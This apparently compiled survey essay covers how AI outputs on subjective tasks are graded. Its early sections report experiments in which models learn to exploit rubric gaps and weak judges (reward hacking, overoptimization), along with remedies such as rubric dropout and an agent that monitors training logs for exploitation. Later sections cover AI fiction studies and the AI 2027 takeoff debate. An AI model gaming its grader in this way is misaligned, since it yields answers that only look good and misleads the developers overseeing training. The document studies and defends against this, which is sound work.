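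Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Claude Opus 5, one of the eleven, then read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible, which a judge scored against an honest answer. A rubric failed if an answer that went beyond the evidence scored at least as well as the honest one. The failure rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5's rubrics to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini's. On 45 of the hardest tasks, the same judge never scored an answer that went beyond the evidence as high as the honest one when it used rubrics based on the researchers' own notes about what the documents supported. This suggests the generated rubrics caused the failures.

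These rates come from questions designed as traps, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary rubrics fail. They also depend on which model decides whether an answer goes beyond the evidence. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the failure rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 made this decision, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Human checking confirmed 38 of 40 verdicts from the original set-up, but given the large differences between models, the headline rates could be much too low.

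Instructions to reward faithful use of the evidence only partly solved the problem. On the 45 hard tasks, the failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. With so few tasks, the first two improvements could be due to chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each task, 27 of the 45 tasks had both failing and successful rubrics. Writing several rubrics and keeping the best might therefore help if the developer had a reliable way to choose.

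### How far the remedies go

The simplest remedy is a stronger training judge. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score started at 0.214. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277. With GPT-OSS-120B, it peaked at 0.319 after 350 steps and stayed close to that level. The stronger judge increased the peak gain by about a third. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers using the physicians' criteria. Because HealthBench also uses rubrics, it would miss much of the damage that the panel saw when comparing answers without rubrics.

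Yang and colleagues tried to make a weak judge harder to exploit. Their method, rubric dropout, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge grades all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison is still fair. On average, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns the same share of the reward as before, but no longer works every time. An answer that is better in many ways does well whichever criteria remain. The researchers suggest that this makes broad improvements easier to learn than tricks, but they have not shown that this explanation is correct.

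They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to make gold judgments on different questions with different rubrics. The table gives the results for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The later score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Field | Criteria used in training | Best gold score | Later gold score |
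|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | A random half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | All | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | A random half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Without dropout, the gold score peaked around step 240 in medicine and step 200 in science, while the training judge's score kept rising. OpenAI researchers measured the same rise and fall for reward models in 2022. Dropout hardly moved the peak. In science, the score still peaked near step 200, but by step 600 it had fallen 16.4 points with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. A developer who knew when to stop would gain almost nothing from dropout in medicine and about two points in science. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't afford a gold judge and may train for too long.

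Leaving out criteria at random works less well when several of them cover much the same thing. If three criteria reward a step-by-step layout and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole. This raised the later gold score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points across two fields and three model sizes. Leaving out about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using all of them, probably because the rest no longer covered enough of what matters. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse. Yang and colleagues ran almost every set-up only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

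Developers can also look for signs that training has gone on too long. In one method from Mahmoud and colleagues, the model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and software then measures the probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, although with the weak judges the training score kept rising to the end or nearly to the end. This method doesn't require a gold judge, but it doesn't detect what the rubric omits.

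Wang and colleagues instead built an AI agent that reads training records and compares early answers with late ones. It had access to the answers and the flawed scores but not the gold scores. Its best version found the exploitation in all six affected runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted flaw, so exploitation will probably be harder to spot with ordinary judges, which have many overlapping flaws.

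None of these methods adds a quality that the rubric left out, so some developers change the rubric itself. According to Yang and colleagues, one group adds a fixed set of penalties for known tricks. Others update the rubric during training, for example by comparing pairs of answers for differences that the existing criteria miss. Updating a rubric, like collecting fresh human comparisons for a reward model, can address new habits in the trained model's answers, but only if a person or a model notices that they are faults. Researchers at Meta have also tried fitting rubrics to expert writing.

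### Comparing whole answers

A judge can also compare answers as wholes, so that nobody has to list every quality in advance. In *ArenaRL* (2026), a judge ranks all the answers to a prompt through a tournament, and an answer's reward depends only on its place:

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1),

where N is the number of answers and the best one has rank 0. With eight answers, the rewards run from 1 down to 0 in steps of 1/7. After the usual subtraction and division, the best answer always gets a weight of about +1.5 and the worst −1.5. A wildly inflated score can't dominate training, but if all eight answers are equally good, the model still learns from differences that don't exist.

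Comparing answers in pairs also takes more judge calls than scoring them separately. With eight answers, comparing every pair takes 28 calls instead of eight (*Reasoning Arena*, 2026). *Reasoning Arena* reduces the number of calls by holding tournaments only when the ordinary checker gives the answers scores too similar to learn from, as when all eight answers to a sum are wrong.

Rankings within a group also can't show progress, because the best of eight poor stories gets the same reward as the best of eight excellent ones. *Tournament Style RL*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, addresses this with a fixed set of reference answers that cover a range of quality. The developer ranks these answers before training. A judge then compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. If there are five references and a story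 beats four of them, its reward is 0.8. One mistaken verdict changes the reward by only 0.2, and a rising average reward means the model is beating more of the same references, at least according to the judge.

This method produced clearly better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models. People who compared the outputs without knowing which method had produced them agreed. Their judgments are stronger evidence of real improvement than the rubric experiments' gold scores, which came from other models.

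Fixed references limit how far the method can go, because once a model beats all of them every time, every answer gets a reward of 1 and the model can learn nothing more from it. The developer then needs better references, which for a short story means finding or writing one better than the model's own. Like the win rates used to train image models, the method also does not correct a judge's consistent preferences.

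## Creative writing as a test case, 2025 and 2026

Short stories pose nearly every grading problem. Readers have different tastes, careful reading takes time, and a striking phrase can seem like good writing until the reader has seen it several times. Researchers still made measurable progress on fiction and other prose in 2025 and 2026 by changing the grader or by training without one.

### Stories by DeepSeek R1 and an OpenAI model

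DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, quickly gained a reputation for creative writing. Justis Mills tested it for *AI Can't Write Good Fiction* by asking for a story that might get into SmokeLong, a leading magazine for very short fiction. In the opening, a woman called Clara finds that her shadow has come loose from her feet and lies under the kitchen table "like a serpent made of smoke".

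In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a story about AI and grief written by an experimental model trained for fiction. The narrator, an AI, admits it made up the two main characters. It says it introduced absence and latency "like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens".

The blogger Nostalgebraist called such phrases "eyeball kicks", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for a flashy move that grabs attention at once. Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, listed tricks that several models shared. The models repeatedly use shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats. They also join something abstract to something physical, as when a boy's laughter spills from a broken jar and pools on the floorboards. R1 also overuses the pattern "not this, but that", and asking it for a different story tends to produce similar writing. Yet one reader who complained that R1 had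 only 20 or 30 stock images also called it the best model for creative writing they had ever used.

### Why the same tricks recur

A common explanation is that developers train models on quick ratings by people with little literary training. A rater who glances at two passages may favor an odd image before noticing that it means little. A model can easily produce such images by combining a few impressive words according to a simple formula.

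This explanation needs correcting for R1, because its helpfulness reward came from comparisons made by another DeepSeek model, not by hurried human raters. That model may have had the same weakness as human raters, or R1 may have picked up the tricks from the examples it imitated. It is only a guess that OpenAI trained its fiction model on human ratings.

DeepSeek used this helpfulness reward to train R1 on tasks without checkable answers, contrary to a common claim in early 2025 that nobody had tried this with reasoning models. The reward scored only R1's final answer, not its reasoning. DeepSeek used it too briefly to show how far the method could go.

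*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot relied more on self-grading for its model Kimi K2. Moonshot first trained the model on preference data to make it a competent judge. One copy then compared pairs of answers from another copy, using rubrics for qualities such as clarity and relevance. Supporters of self-grading argue that judging is easier than writing. Someone who has never written fiction can often tell good from bad, and would probably improve after a year of practice even without a teacher. Critics reply that the model will learn to write whatever it grades highly, and that under heavy training this will no longer be good writing.

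Even an accurate grader can miss repetition if it grades one story at a time. Suppose 5% of a model's stories contain a living shadow, and readers prefer a story with one 55% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the shadow is worth 0.2 points. With the drift penalty from OpenAI's summarization experiments (β = 0.05), training that fully maximizes the reward minus the penalty multiplies the odds of a shadow by e^(0.2/0.05), or more than 50. The shadow then appears in 74% of stories. No reader made a serious mistake, and each story may be slightly better than before, but anyone who reads ten will find the shadows repetitive.

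*Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of training on preferences, citing models that won't write unrhymed poetry. Developers could counter this by showing raters several stories by the same model or by rewarding variety across a batch. Better raters alone wouldn't solve the problem if they still judged each story separately.

### Fine-tuning on one author's books

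In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested whether AI could match trained writers. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They all received the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

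Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage or, in separate comparisons, the one closer to the author's style. The readers were the same 28 writers, who served as experts and never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. Each copy then learned to write the original passages from their descriptions. This training is next-word prediction, like Meena's, so it needs no grader. The researchers left the test passages out of the training data.

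The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| | Experts, style | Experts, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI given instructions only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's books | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The percentages in the first row are derived from the study's odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. For example, the odds ratio for the experts' judgments of style after fine-tuning is 8.16. This is the odds of choosing the AI passage (0.74/0.26) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (0.26/0.74), which is the same as squaring the odds of choosing the AI passage.

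General readers preferred prose from AI models that hadn't been fine-tuned, but experts clearly disliked it. Training on the general readers' choices would therefore probably have made the models worse by the experts' standards. This supports the reasoning behind the complaint about untrained raters, though it doesn't explain R1.

Expert judgments also offered more to learn from, because experts agreed with each other more often than general readers did. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if readers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. When readers compared the quality of the unassisted AI's passages with human ones, kappa was 0.41 for experts and 0.08 for general readers. With the fine-tuned models, it rose to 0.67 for experts, which implies that two experts picked the same passage about 84% of the time. Experts chose the AI passage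 only 58% of the time overall, so they mostly agreed about individual passages rather than sharing a general preference for AI or human writing. Taste in prose can therefore be fairly consistent, at least among people with similar training.

Fine-tuning also removed many of the signs of AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detectability and the experts' dislike before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards. Fine-tuning cost a median of only $81 per author. Models trained on more text did not produce better results, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly changed how the model used abilities it already had.

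The experts' preference for the fine-tuned models is less certain on quality than on style. The 95% interval for quality runs from about 52% to 63%, and there were only 30 fine-tuned AI passages, one per author. The two rows of the table also differ in more than training, because the first covers three models and 50 authors, while the second covers only GPT-4o and 30 authors.

The task also favored the AI. The instructions supplied the events, and 450 words leave little room for plot errors. The human writers had no time limit, but they were imitating another author rather than writing in their own voices. These conditions can't explain the whole result, because the experts had rejected AI passages written to the same kind of instructions. But Chakrabarty and colleagues showed that AI could beat trained writers at imitating Han Kang for a page, which is easier than doing so for a whole novel.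 A developer who wants an AI to write in an original voice also has no existing books in that voice to train it on.

### Meta's rubrics fitted to expert writing

In September 2026 Jason Weston, a researcher at Meta, claimed that he and his colleagues had solved the problem of AI slop, a common name for low-quality AI text. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that only 38 human judgments supported the word "solved". *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

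Li and colleagues first showed that ordinary model judges could badly mislead a model being trained to write. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from a computer science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. The judges preferred the AI version to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 helped generate, the AI version scored higher every time.

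These rubrics mostly listed the paper's claims, methods and results. A replacement introduction that restated the whole paper therefore scored well, while the original lost points for details that its authors had deliberately left out. Li and colleagues assume that the published section was better, without having had people check each pair. The assumption is reasonable for well-written papers, but the experts in the fiction study did not always prefer the human text.

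To correct the rubrics, the researchers used published writing as the standard:

1. They collected passages by expert writers and had a model write a rival version of each.
2. A language model followed a set of instructions to write a rubric for each passage, and a judge used it to score both versions.
3. Another model examined the scores and the worst failures, then revised the instructions so that the human versions would score higher by a wider margin.
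4. They repeated this several times and kept the best instructions.

The researchers told the revising model to look for real differences in quality and ignore superficial signs of who had written the text. They also limited the length of the instructions so that the model couldn't keep adding criteria.

In a trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, the AI versions at first scored 4.2 points higher than the human versions on the papers kept for testing. After five rubric revisions, the human versions led by 2.76. The new rubrics gave credit for choosing what mattered and keeping to the section's purpose. They also seem to measure more than whether a person wrote the text, since human authors led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on papers that the researchers had classed as high quality but by only 0.37 on low-quality ones.

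The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, using the new rubrics as rewards. They fitted a second set of rubrics to the faults that remained and trained the model again. They used a third set only for testing. GPT-5.6, which was not the judge during training, scored the results on a scale that fixed the human originals at 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
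|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

A model can improve by one set of criteria while getting worse by another. In the first round, the model's score rose by 2.9 points on the first rubrics, but refitting the rubrics revealed that its score on the second fell by 3.4.

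Li and colleagues rank each writer by its lowest score. Their model comes first with 9.6, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4. The two models tie on the third rubrics, the only ones Li's model was not trained on, which is still an impressive result for a much cheaper model. But most of the models, including the untrained Qwen, score above the human originals on the second rubrics, so a rubric fitted to expose one model's faults may still overrate other models.

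Evidence for the method from human judges is limited. In 18 blind comparisons on papers they had written, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. They preferred its story continuations 19 times out of 20. These results are unlikely to be due to luck, but the judges could have been biased because they had designed the training and knew which faults it was meant to remove. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so the 38 judgments can't show whether it writes as well as people or leading commercial models.

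For the story task, the model read part of a public-domain book and continued from the middle of a scene. The researchers fitted the rubrics partly to lesser-known works by Pulitzer and Nobel winners, to reduce the chance that models had memorized them. One round of training raised Qwen's score from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for Claude Opus 5, the best commercial model. The researchers had no second set of rubrics for stories, so they could not check for the kind of decline that appeared after one round with papers.

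Simple counts did show that training had lengthened the model's sentences from an average of 13 words to 27, while the original authors averaged 17. The model also went from using too few semicolons to using too many. When the researchers added a reward from a program that compared such features with the author's text, the average sentence fell to 20 words. The rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the judge had apparently not detected the difference. A short program may grade features like these better than a large model does.

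The method worked much less well for Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues think their training judge, another Qwen model, may have been too weak. In a separate test, the weakest judge they tried ranked AI writing above human writing for both stories and Wikipedia articles, even with the fitted rubrics.

Another approach is to go back to experts whenever a grader becomes unreliable. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train a model against a proxy until overoptimization begins, then collect new expert comments and update the proxy. They designed the method for subjects where experts can judge well but have time to review only a few outputs. Published prose is cheaper than new expert comments, but it can't reveal a fault that appears only in the trained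 model's writing unless a judge notices the difference.

### How critics rate newer models

Critics were still unimpressed in 2026. *Why We Like Things* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the critic Celine Nguyen, who wrote in August that even Claude Opus 4.8 had not produced a short story she enjoyed more than those of Lydia Davis or Jessi Jezewska Stevens. In July, the newsletter *AI #176 Part 1* described AI prose, particularly Claude's, as increasingly hard to read, but left open whether most people cared.

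These opinions are compatible with the fiction study. Nguyen compared Claude with two admired authors, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues compared AI with trained writers imitating admired authors. Nguyen also knew which stories came from an AI, which may have affected her enjoyment. General readers seem easier to please. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

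Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 5.9 on Meta's story rubrics, below the 6.8 of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. On Wikipedia articles, the newer model scored 8.2 and the older one 7.6. These scores came from a model judge, so they are weak evidence of expert opinion, but they give no sign that each new model writes better fiction than the last.

Altman expects AI to improve slowly at creative writing. Sun (2026), in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, contrasts his guess that even GPT-7 might manage only the equivalent of "a real poet's okay poem" with his predictions that AI will discover all of physics.

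### Whether taste can be trained

The essay *Infinite midwit* argues that better AI writing is out of reach. It divides intelligence into an objective kind, which developers can train and check, and a subjective kind, which they can't. AI prose is grammatical but leaves the reader cold, and nobody can measure what is missing. Since developers can't reduce a fault they can't measure, the essay concludes that larger models will not solve the problem.

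Li and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that existing reinforcement learning methods are good enough to produce even superhuman writing and that the only problem is the graders, which reward slop and miss expert quality. Published books and papers already contain plenty of examples for building better graders.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether people need to describe a quality before they can train for it. Earlier work with reward models suggests they don't, since people taught a robot to do a backflip just by choosing between clips. The experts in the fiction study agreed about most passages, and fine-tuning on books changed their verdict without anybody defining good prose. The strong claim that nobody can measure literary quality is therefore hard to defend, at least for short passages.

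These results don't rule out a weaker version of the claim. The fine-tuned models learned their taste in prose from existing authors, and their instructions specified what to write about. Choosing a subject worth a story, or abandoning a competent but dull draft, may depend on judgments that finished books don't record, since a published novel rarely shows the versions its author threw away.

Some critics instead think the obstacle is commercial. They argue that taste consists largely of rejecting things, while companies want assistants that please everyone. If the critics are right, a model built for one kind of reader could write well even if general chatbots stayed bland. The success of models trained on a single author fits this explanation, but it could also mean that models had only lacked good data.

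If taste can't be trained, training with better rubrics should keep producing new mannerisms, and expert readers who had no part in the training should see little improvement. If the only problem is a lack of data and judges, those readers should notice the gains, and each new set of rubrics should reveal fewer faults. A cheap test would be to repeat the Wikipedia training with a stronger judge. Li and colleagues blame a weak judge for the result, and if they are right, the score should rise well above 4.0.

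Fiction would need a more demanding experiment, in which experts read several complete stories by the same model without knowing their source, and the model chooses its own subjects. Even if the model did well, the present method would soon stop showing how to improve it. The method relies on the gap between AI and expert prose, so once the rubrics no longer detect one, further improvement depends on someone recognizing writing that is better than the experts' own.

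## The dispute over whether automated research removes the limit, from April 2025

An AI system that did its own research could run the experiments needed to build a better story-writing model much faster than people can, but somebody or something would still have to judge the stories. Public argument over how much this matters began in April 2025, when a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and surpasses people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027.

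### What AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explained the reasoning behind the scenario's final months. They assumed a company would have a superhuman coder by March 2027. For each later milestone, they guessed how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI help or extra computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date | Human-only time to next milestone | Research speed-up |
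|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding work, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's whole job, but faster and in many copies | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any person | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
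| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than any person | April 2028 | – | 2,000 |

A speed-up of 5 means one week of work with AI improves the software as much as five weeks without it. The human-only times add up to roughly 118 years, which the forecast shortens to 13 months. Its 80% range for the date of the last milestone runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accounted for bottlenecks. They guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. They also acknowledged that reliable answers seem very hard to get for training an AI on research tasks, such as picking out the most promising recent breakthroughs.

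They gave a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would take new science, possibly because research is so much harder to evaluate than code. They thought people would need about five years to develop that science. The coder's fivefold speed-up would cut this to a year, but only if faster coding helps with this problem as much as with others, which is doubtful if the missing science is a way to tell good research from bad.

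The forecasters have since moved their predicted dates later. In May 2025, an update to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) lowered the probability of a superhuman coder arriving by 2027. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, partly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

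### Newman's argument and Amdahl's law

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman called the forecast a bet against Amdahl's law. He pointed out that AI research involves much more than designing and running experiments. People also collect and clean data, design tests, check safety and try a model out to get a feel for it. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. He could not see how any research organization, however automated, could quickly improve AI at subjective tasks if the outputs are hard to evaluate.

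Amdahl's law comes from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used the idea in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than one might hope. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose a team trying to improve an AI's fiction works in ten-day cycles, with eight days of experiments and two days in which experts grade the stories. If automation makes the experiments 50 times faster, they take 0.16 days and the whole cycle takes 2.16 days, which is about 4.6 times faster than before. Even if the experiments were instant, the two days of grading would remain, so the cycle could not become more than 5 times faster.

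AI 2027's 2,000-fold speedup can be reached in this way only if the part of the work that gets no faster takes up less than 0.05% of the original time, or about one hour in a working year.

The ceiling depends on how the grading changes, as these variations on the ten-day cycle show. Experiments take 0.16 days in each.

| How the team grades | Grading time per cycle | Whole cycle | Speed-up | Ceiling |
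|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts grade as before | 2 days | 2.16 days | 4.6 | 5 |
| AI helps the experts work four times faster | 0.5 days | 0.66 days | 15 | 20 |
| Experts grade only one cycle in ten | 0.2 days on average | 0.36 days | 28 | 50 |
| AI does all the grading, 50 times faster | 0.04 days | 0.20 days | 50 | None from grading |

A company could also hire more experts. Twenty readers could get through a thousand short stories in an afternoon. More readers would help less with a novel, which takes each of them many hours, or with career advice that takes years to prove right or wrong. Newman's argument is therefore strongest where a single judgment takes a long time.

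An AI grader removes the delay, but its judgments may be less accurate. Suppose each cycle tests one change to the model, and the experts are right 90% of the time about whether it helped, while the AI is right 75% of the time. If a wrong judgment sets the model back as far as a right one moves it forward, 100 cycles produce 80 net steps forward with the experts and 50 with the AI. Because the AI's cycles are 50 times faster than the original cycles with experts, the team still progresses about 31 times faster.

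Systematic errors, by contrast, do damage sooner when training rounds are faster. In the earlier example of a grader with a slight bias toward showy answers, showy answers overtook good ones after 63 rounds of training. The developer would have 21 months to notice the problem at ten days per round, but less than two weeks at 0.2 days per round.

### Better choices instead of faster work

The forecasters had anticipated the appeal to Amdahl's law. They described a hypothetical AI that is no faster than people at running experiments but far better at choosing them. If running experiments takes half of the researchers' time, this AI could still exceed the twofold speed-up that the law seems to allow, because the experiments it chose would teach researchers more. In the ten-day cycle, if better choices made each experiment as informative as three ordinary ones, the total gain would rise from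 4.6 to 13.9.

This is a sound objection to applying the formula mechanically, because the formula assumes that the amount of work stays the same. Newman replied that AI research has too many different parts for progress to be a simple product of two factors, and that he expected AI to become good at choosing experiments much later than it became good at running them. An AI that can't tell which stories are better will also struggle to choose experiments that improve them.

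Another commenter suggested that AI could learn which experiments to run by studying a company's research logs or interviews with its staff. Such logs record which experiments worked, but where the original researchers had no good way to judge a result, the AI would have the same problem.

### A superhuman researcher by definition

Ryan Greenblatt argued that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to match or surpass the best human researchers at every part of the job, including whichever part would otherwise slow the work down. If an AI can't judge the results of some experiments and this holds up its research, it hasn't reached the milestone.

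Newman had imagined research as 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI helps little with ten of them, those ten still take at least 1% of the original time, so the overall speed-up can't exceed 100. Greenblatt replied that the forecast's superhuman researcher does every task 30 times faster than people and runs in 30 times as many copies. Even if it were only as good as people at those ten activities, it would do them 30 times faster, which raises the limit to 3,000.

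He also asked Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the world's 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than normal. He expected pure mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster, since the copies could do everything the originals could. The same reasoning would apply to fiction if the copies were of excellent editors. Grading is slow in the ten-day cycle only because the graders are human, and the copies would grade 1,000 times faster.

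Greenblatt's argument is valid, but it doesn't establish when an AI will meet the definition. He suggested that Newman's real disagreement was about how long it would take to go from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and Newman largely agreed.

The definition also doesn't cover collecting people's judgments. The best AI researcher in the world pays readers to say whether they like a story, and an AI that did the same job 30 times faster might still have to ask them. Greenblatt said that AI research hardly ever needs expertise from other fields, but he made an exception for getting data from people. Lifland thought the forecast should treat data collection separately. Greenblatt expected AI to eventually stop needing such data, but that prediction doesn't follow from the definition.

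### Improving writing without being a writer

Newman asked whether a superhuman AI researcher would have to be superhuman at creative writing to improve the writing of later models. Greenblatt answered that human researchers improve AI writing without being great writers. He thought developers could probably make an AI superhuman at creative writing without understanding the subject well, using only the vast amount of text on the internet.

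The fiction experiment in which Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned models on novelists' books supports the first part of this answer. An automated researcher could use the same books, so for this kind of progress it would need human judgments only for the final check.

The claim that existing text is enough to train a model to write at a superhuman level has less support, because training a model to predict text doesn't reward it for writing a story better than any in the data.

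### Long projects without intermediate grades

Lifland questioned the assumption that coding is easy to grade. A program can check a task that takes a few hours, but a project that takes months includes many vague decisions with no obvious test. He therefore thought that AI would not automate long coding projects much earlier than other work with vague goals, and that the methods that solved one problem would help solve the other.

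If a team makes 500 decisions during a software project and the finished program fails its tests, the failure doesn't show which decisions were bad. Similarly, a poor review of a novel may not show which chapter caused it. But the tests are still a fairly reliable measure of the finished program, whereas readers may disagree about the finished novel. A method that learns from delayed feedback would help with the program, but it wouldn't make judgments of the novel more reliable.

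Newman also saw that the argument could push the forecast date later. If a superhuman coder needs good judgment about vague, months-long work, it is already close to a general AI, and people would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help.

Greenblatt's 2026 trials of AI agents on long software projects suggest that the gap between coding ability and judgment can be larger than Lifland expected, though such projects may be unusually easy to divide into testable tasks.

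### Taste and learning from few examples

Kokotajlo agreed with Greenblatt's objections and thought the forecast had already allowed for bottlenecks. Lifland added that research taste seemed to him the most important skill and fairly general across fields. The forecast needs a claim like this for its last step, in which an AI that excels at AI research soon excels at everything else. One reader complained that such an important step had far too little argument behind it. Lifland conceded that the forecast lacked a thorough justification for the step, but gave two reasons for believing it.

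One argument was that AI research takes sustained, independent work in many situations, so an AI that had mastered such work could do well in other fields too. Skills such as planning and noticing when one is stuck seem likely to carry over. It's less clear why mastering research would help an AI tell a moving ending from a sentimental one. By 2026 Greenblatt himself suspected that taste transfers poorly from one field to another.

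Lifland's other reason, which is more relevant to weak grading, was that a superhuman researcher would learn from much less data than people need, so it could quickly learn what a new task required. OpenAI's summarization researchers trained their reward model on about 65,000 comparisons. Making that many comparisons of thousand-word stories would take more than five years of full-time reading, at ten minutes per comparison. If an AI could learn an editor's taste from 200 comparisons, the editor could provide them in less than a week.

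The reward models in OpenAI's 2022 experiments needed about ten times as many examples to do much better than chance. But learning from fewer examples would help little when judgments take years to arrive or the people making them are wrong.

### Speed and quality

Newman's main reply was that speed and numbers can't replace quality. If AI systems are bad at choosing experiments, a huge number of them working fast may still be of little use. The same problem could arise in teaching an AI to run a business, if people have to judge strategic plans because AI can't. Newman was thinking of the period before AI matches people at everything, so Greenblatt's definition doesn't address this point.

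He acknowledged that a developer can sometimes turn speed into quality by generating many outputs and keeping the best one, but only with a good way to identify it. A weak grader therefore limits this method, called best-of-n selection.

Another reply to Newman described a hypothetical AI company with the same computers as OpenAI but only 300 employees, all mediocre and thinking 100 times more slowly than normal. It would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI. The argument was that if worse and slower researchers can cause a big slowdown, better and faster ones should be able to cause a big speed-up.

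This symmetry fails when one step takes a fixed amount of time. In the ten-day cycle, making the experiments 50 times slower would stretch the cycle to 402 days, about 40 times its original length. Making them 50 times faster would shorten the cycle by a factor of only 4.6. A company could therefore lose much more from slow researchers than it would gain from fast ones.

### What Newman conceded

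In a follow-up essay, Newman accepted that he had misunderstood the milestones and withdrew his prediction that Amdahl's law would limit progress after AI reached each one. He said he might now expect AI to take longer to reach them, because they required much broader abilities than he had thought. He still found speed-ups of hundreds or thousands of times hard to believe, but admitted that his intuition could be wrong.

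He thought the disagreement now depended partly on how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks and tasks whose results are hard to check. The other main uncertainty was whether AI could speed up research so much with roughly the same computers, human experts and human data. He wanted someone to list everything that goes into making a new model, since outsiders could not otherwise tell which activities might slow the others.

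The exchange showed that a superhuman researcher, as AI 2027 defined one, would already have overcome any limit that subjective tasks place on its own research. It did not refute Newman's original point about those tasks.

### Three separate questions

The participants often moved between asking whether AI can do the grading, whether it needs less grading, and whether subjective tasks matter for AI research.

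If AI can grade subjective work as well as good human judges, it removes the delay from every cycle. Greenblatt's definition assumes that AI can do this for any judgment that researchers make themselves. In the experiments with model judges, better judges and fitted rubrics helped, but models still learned to exploit qualities that the rubrics left out.

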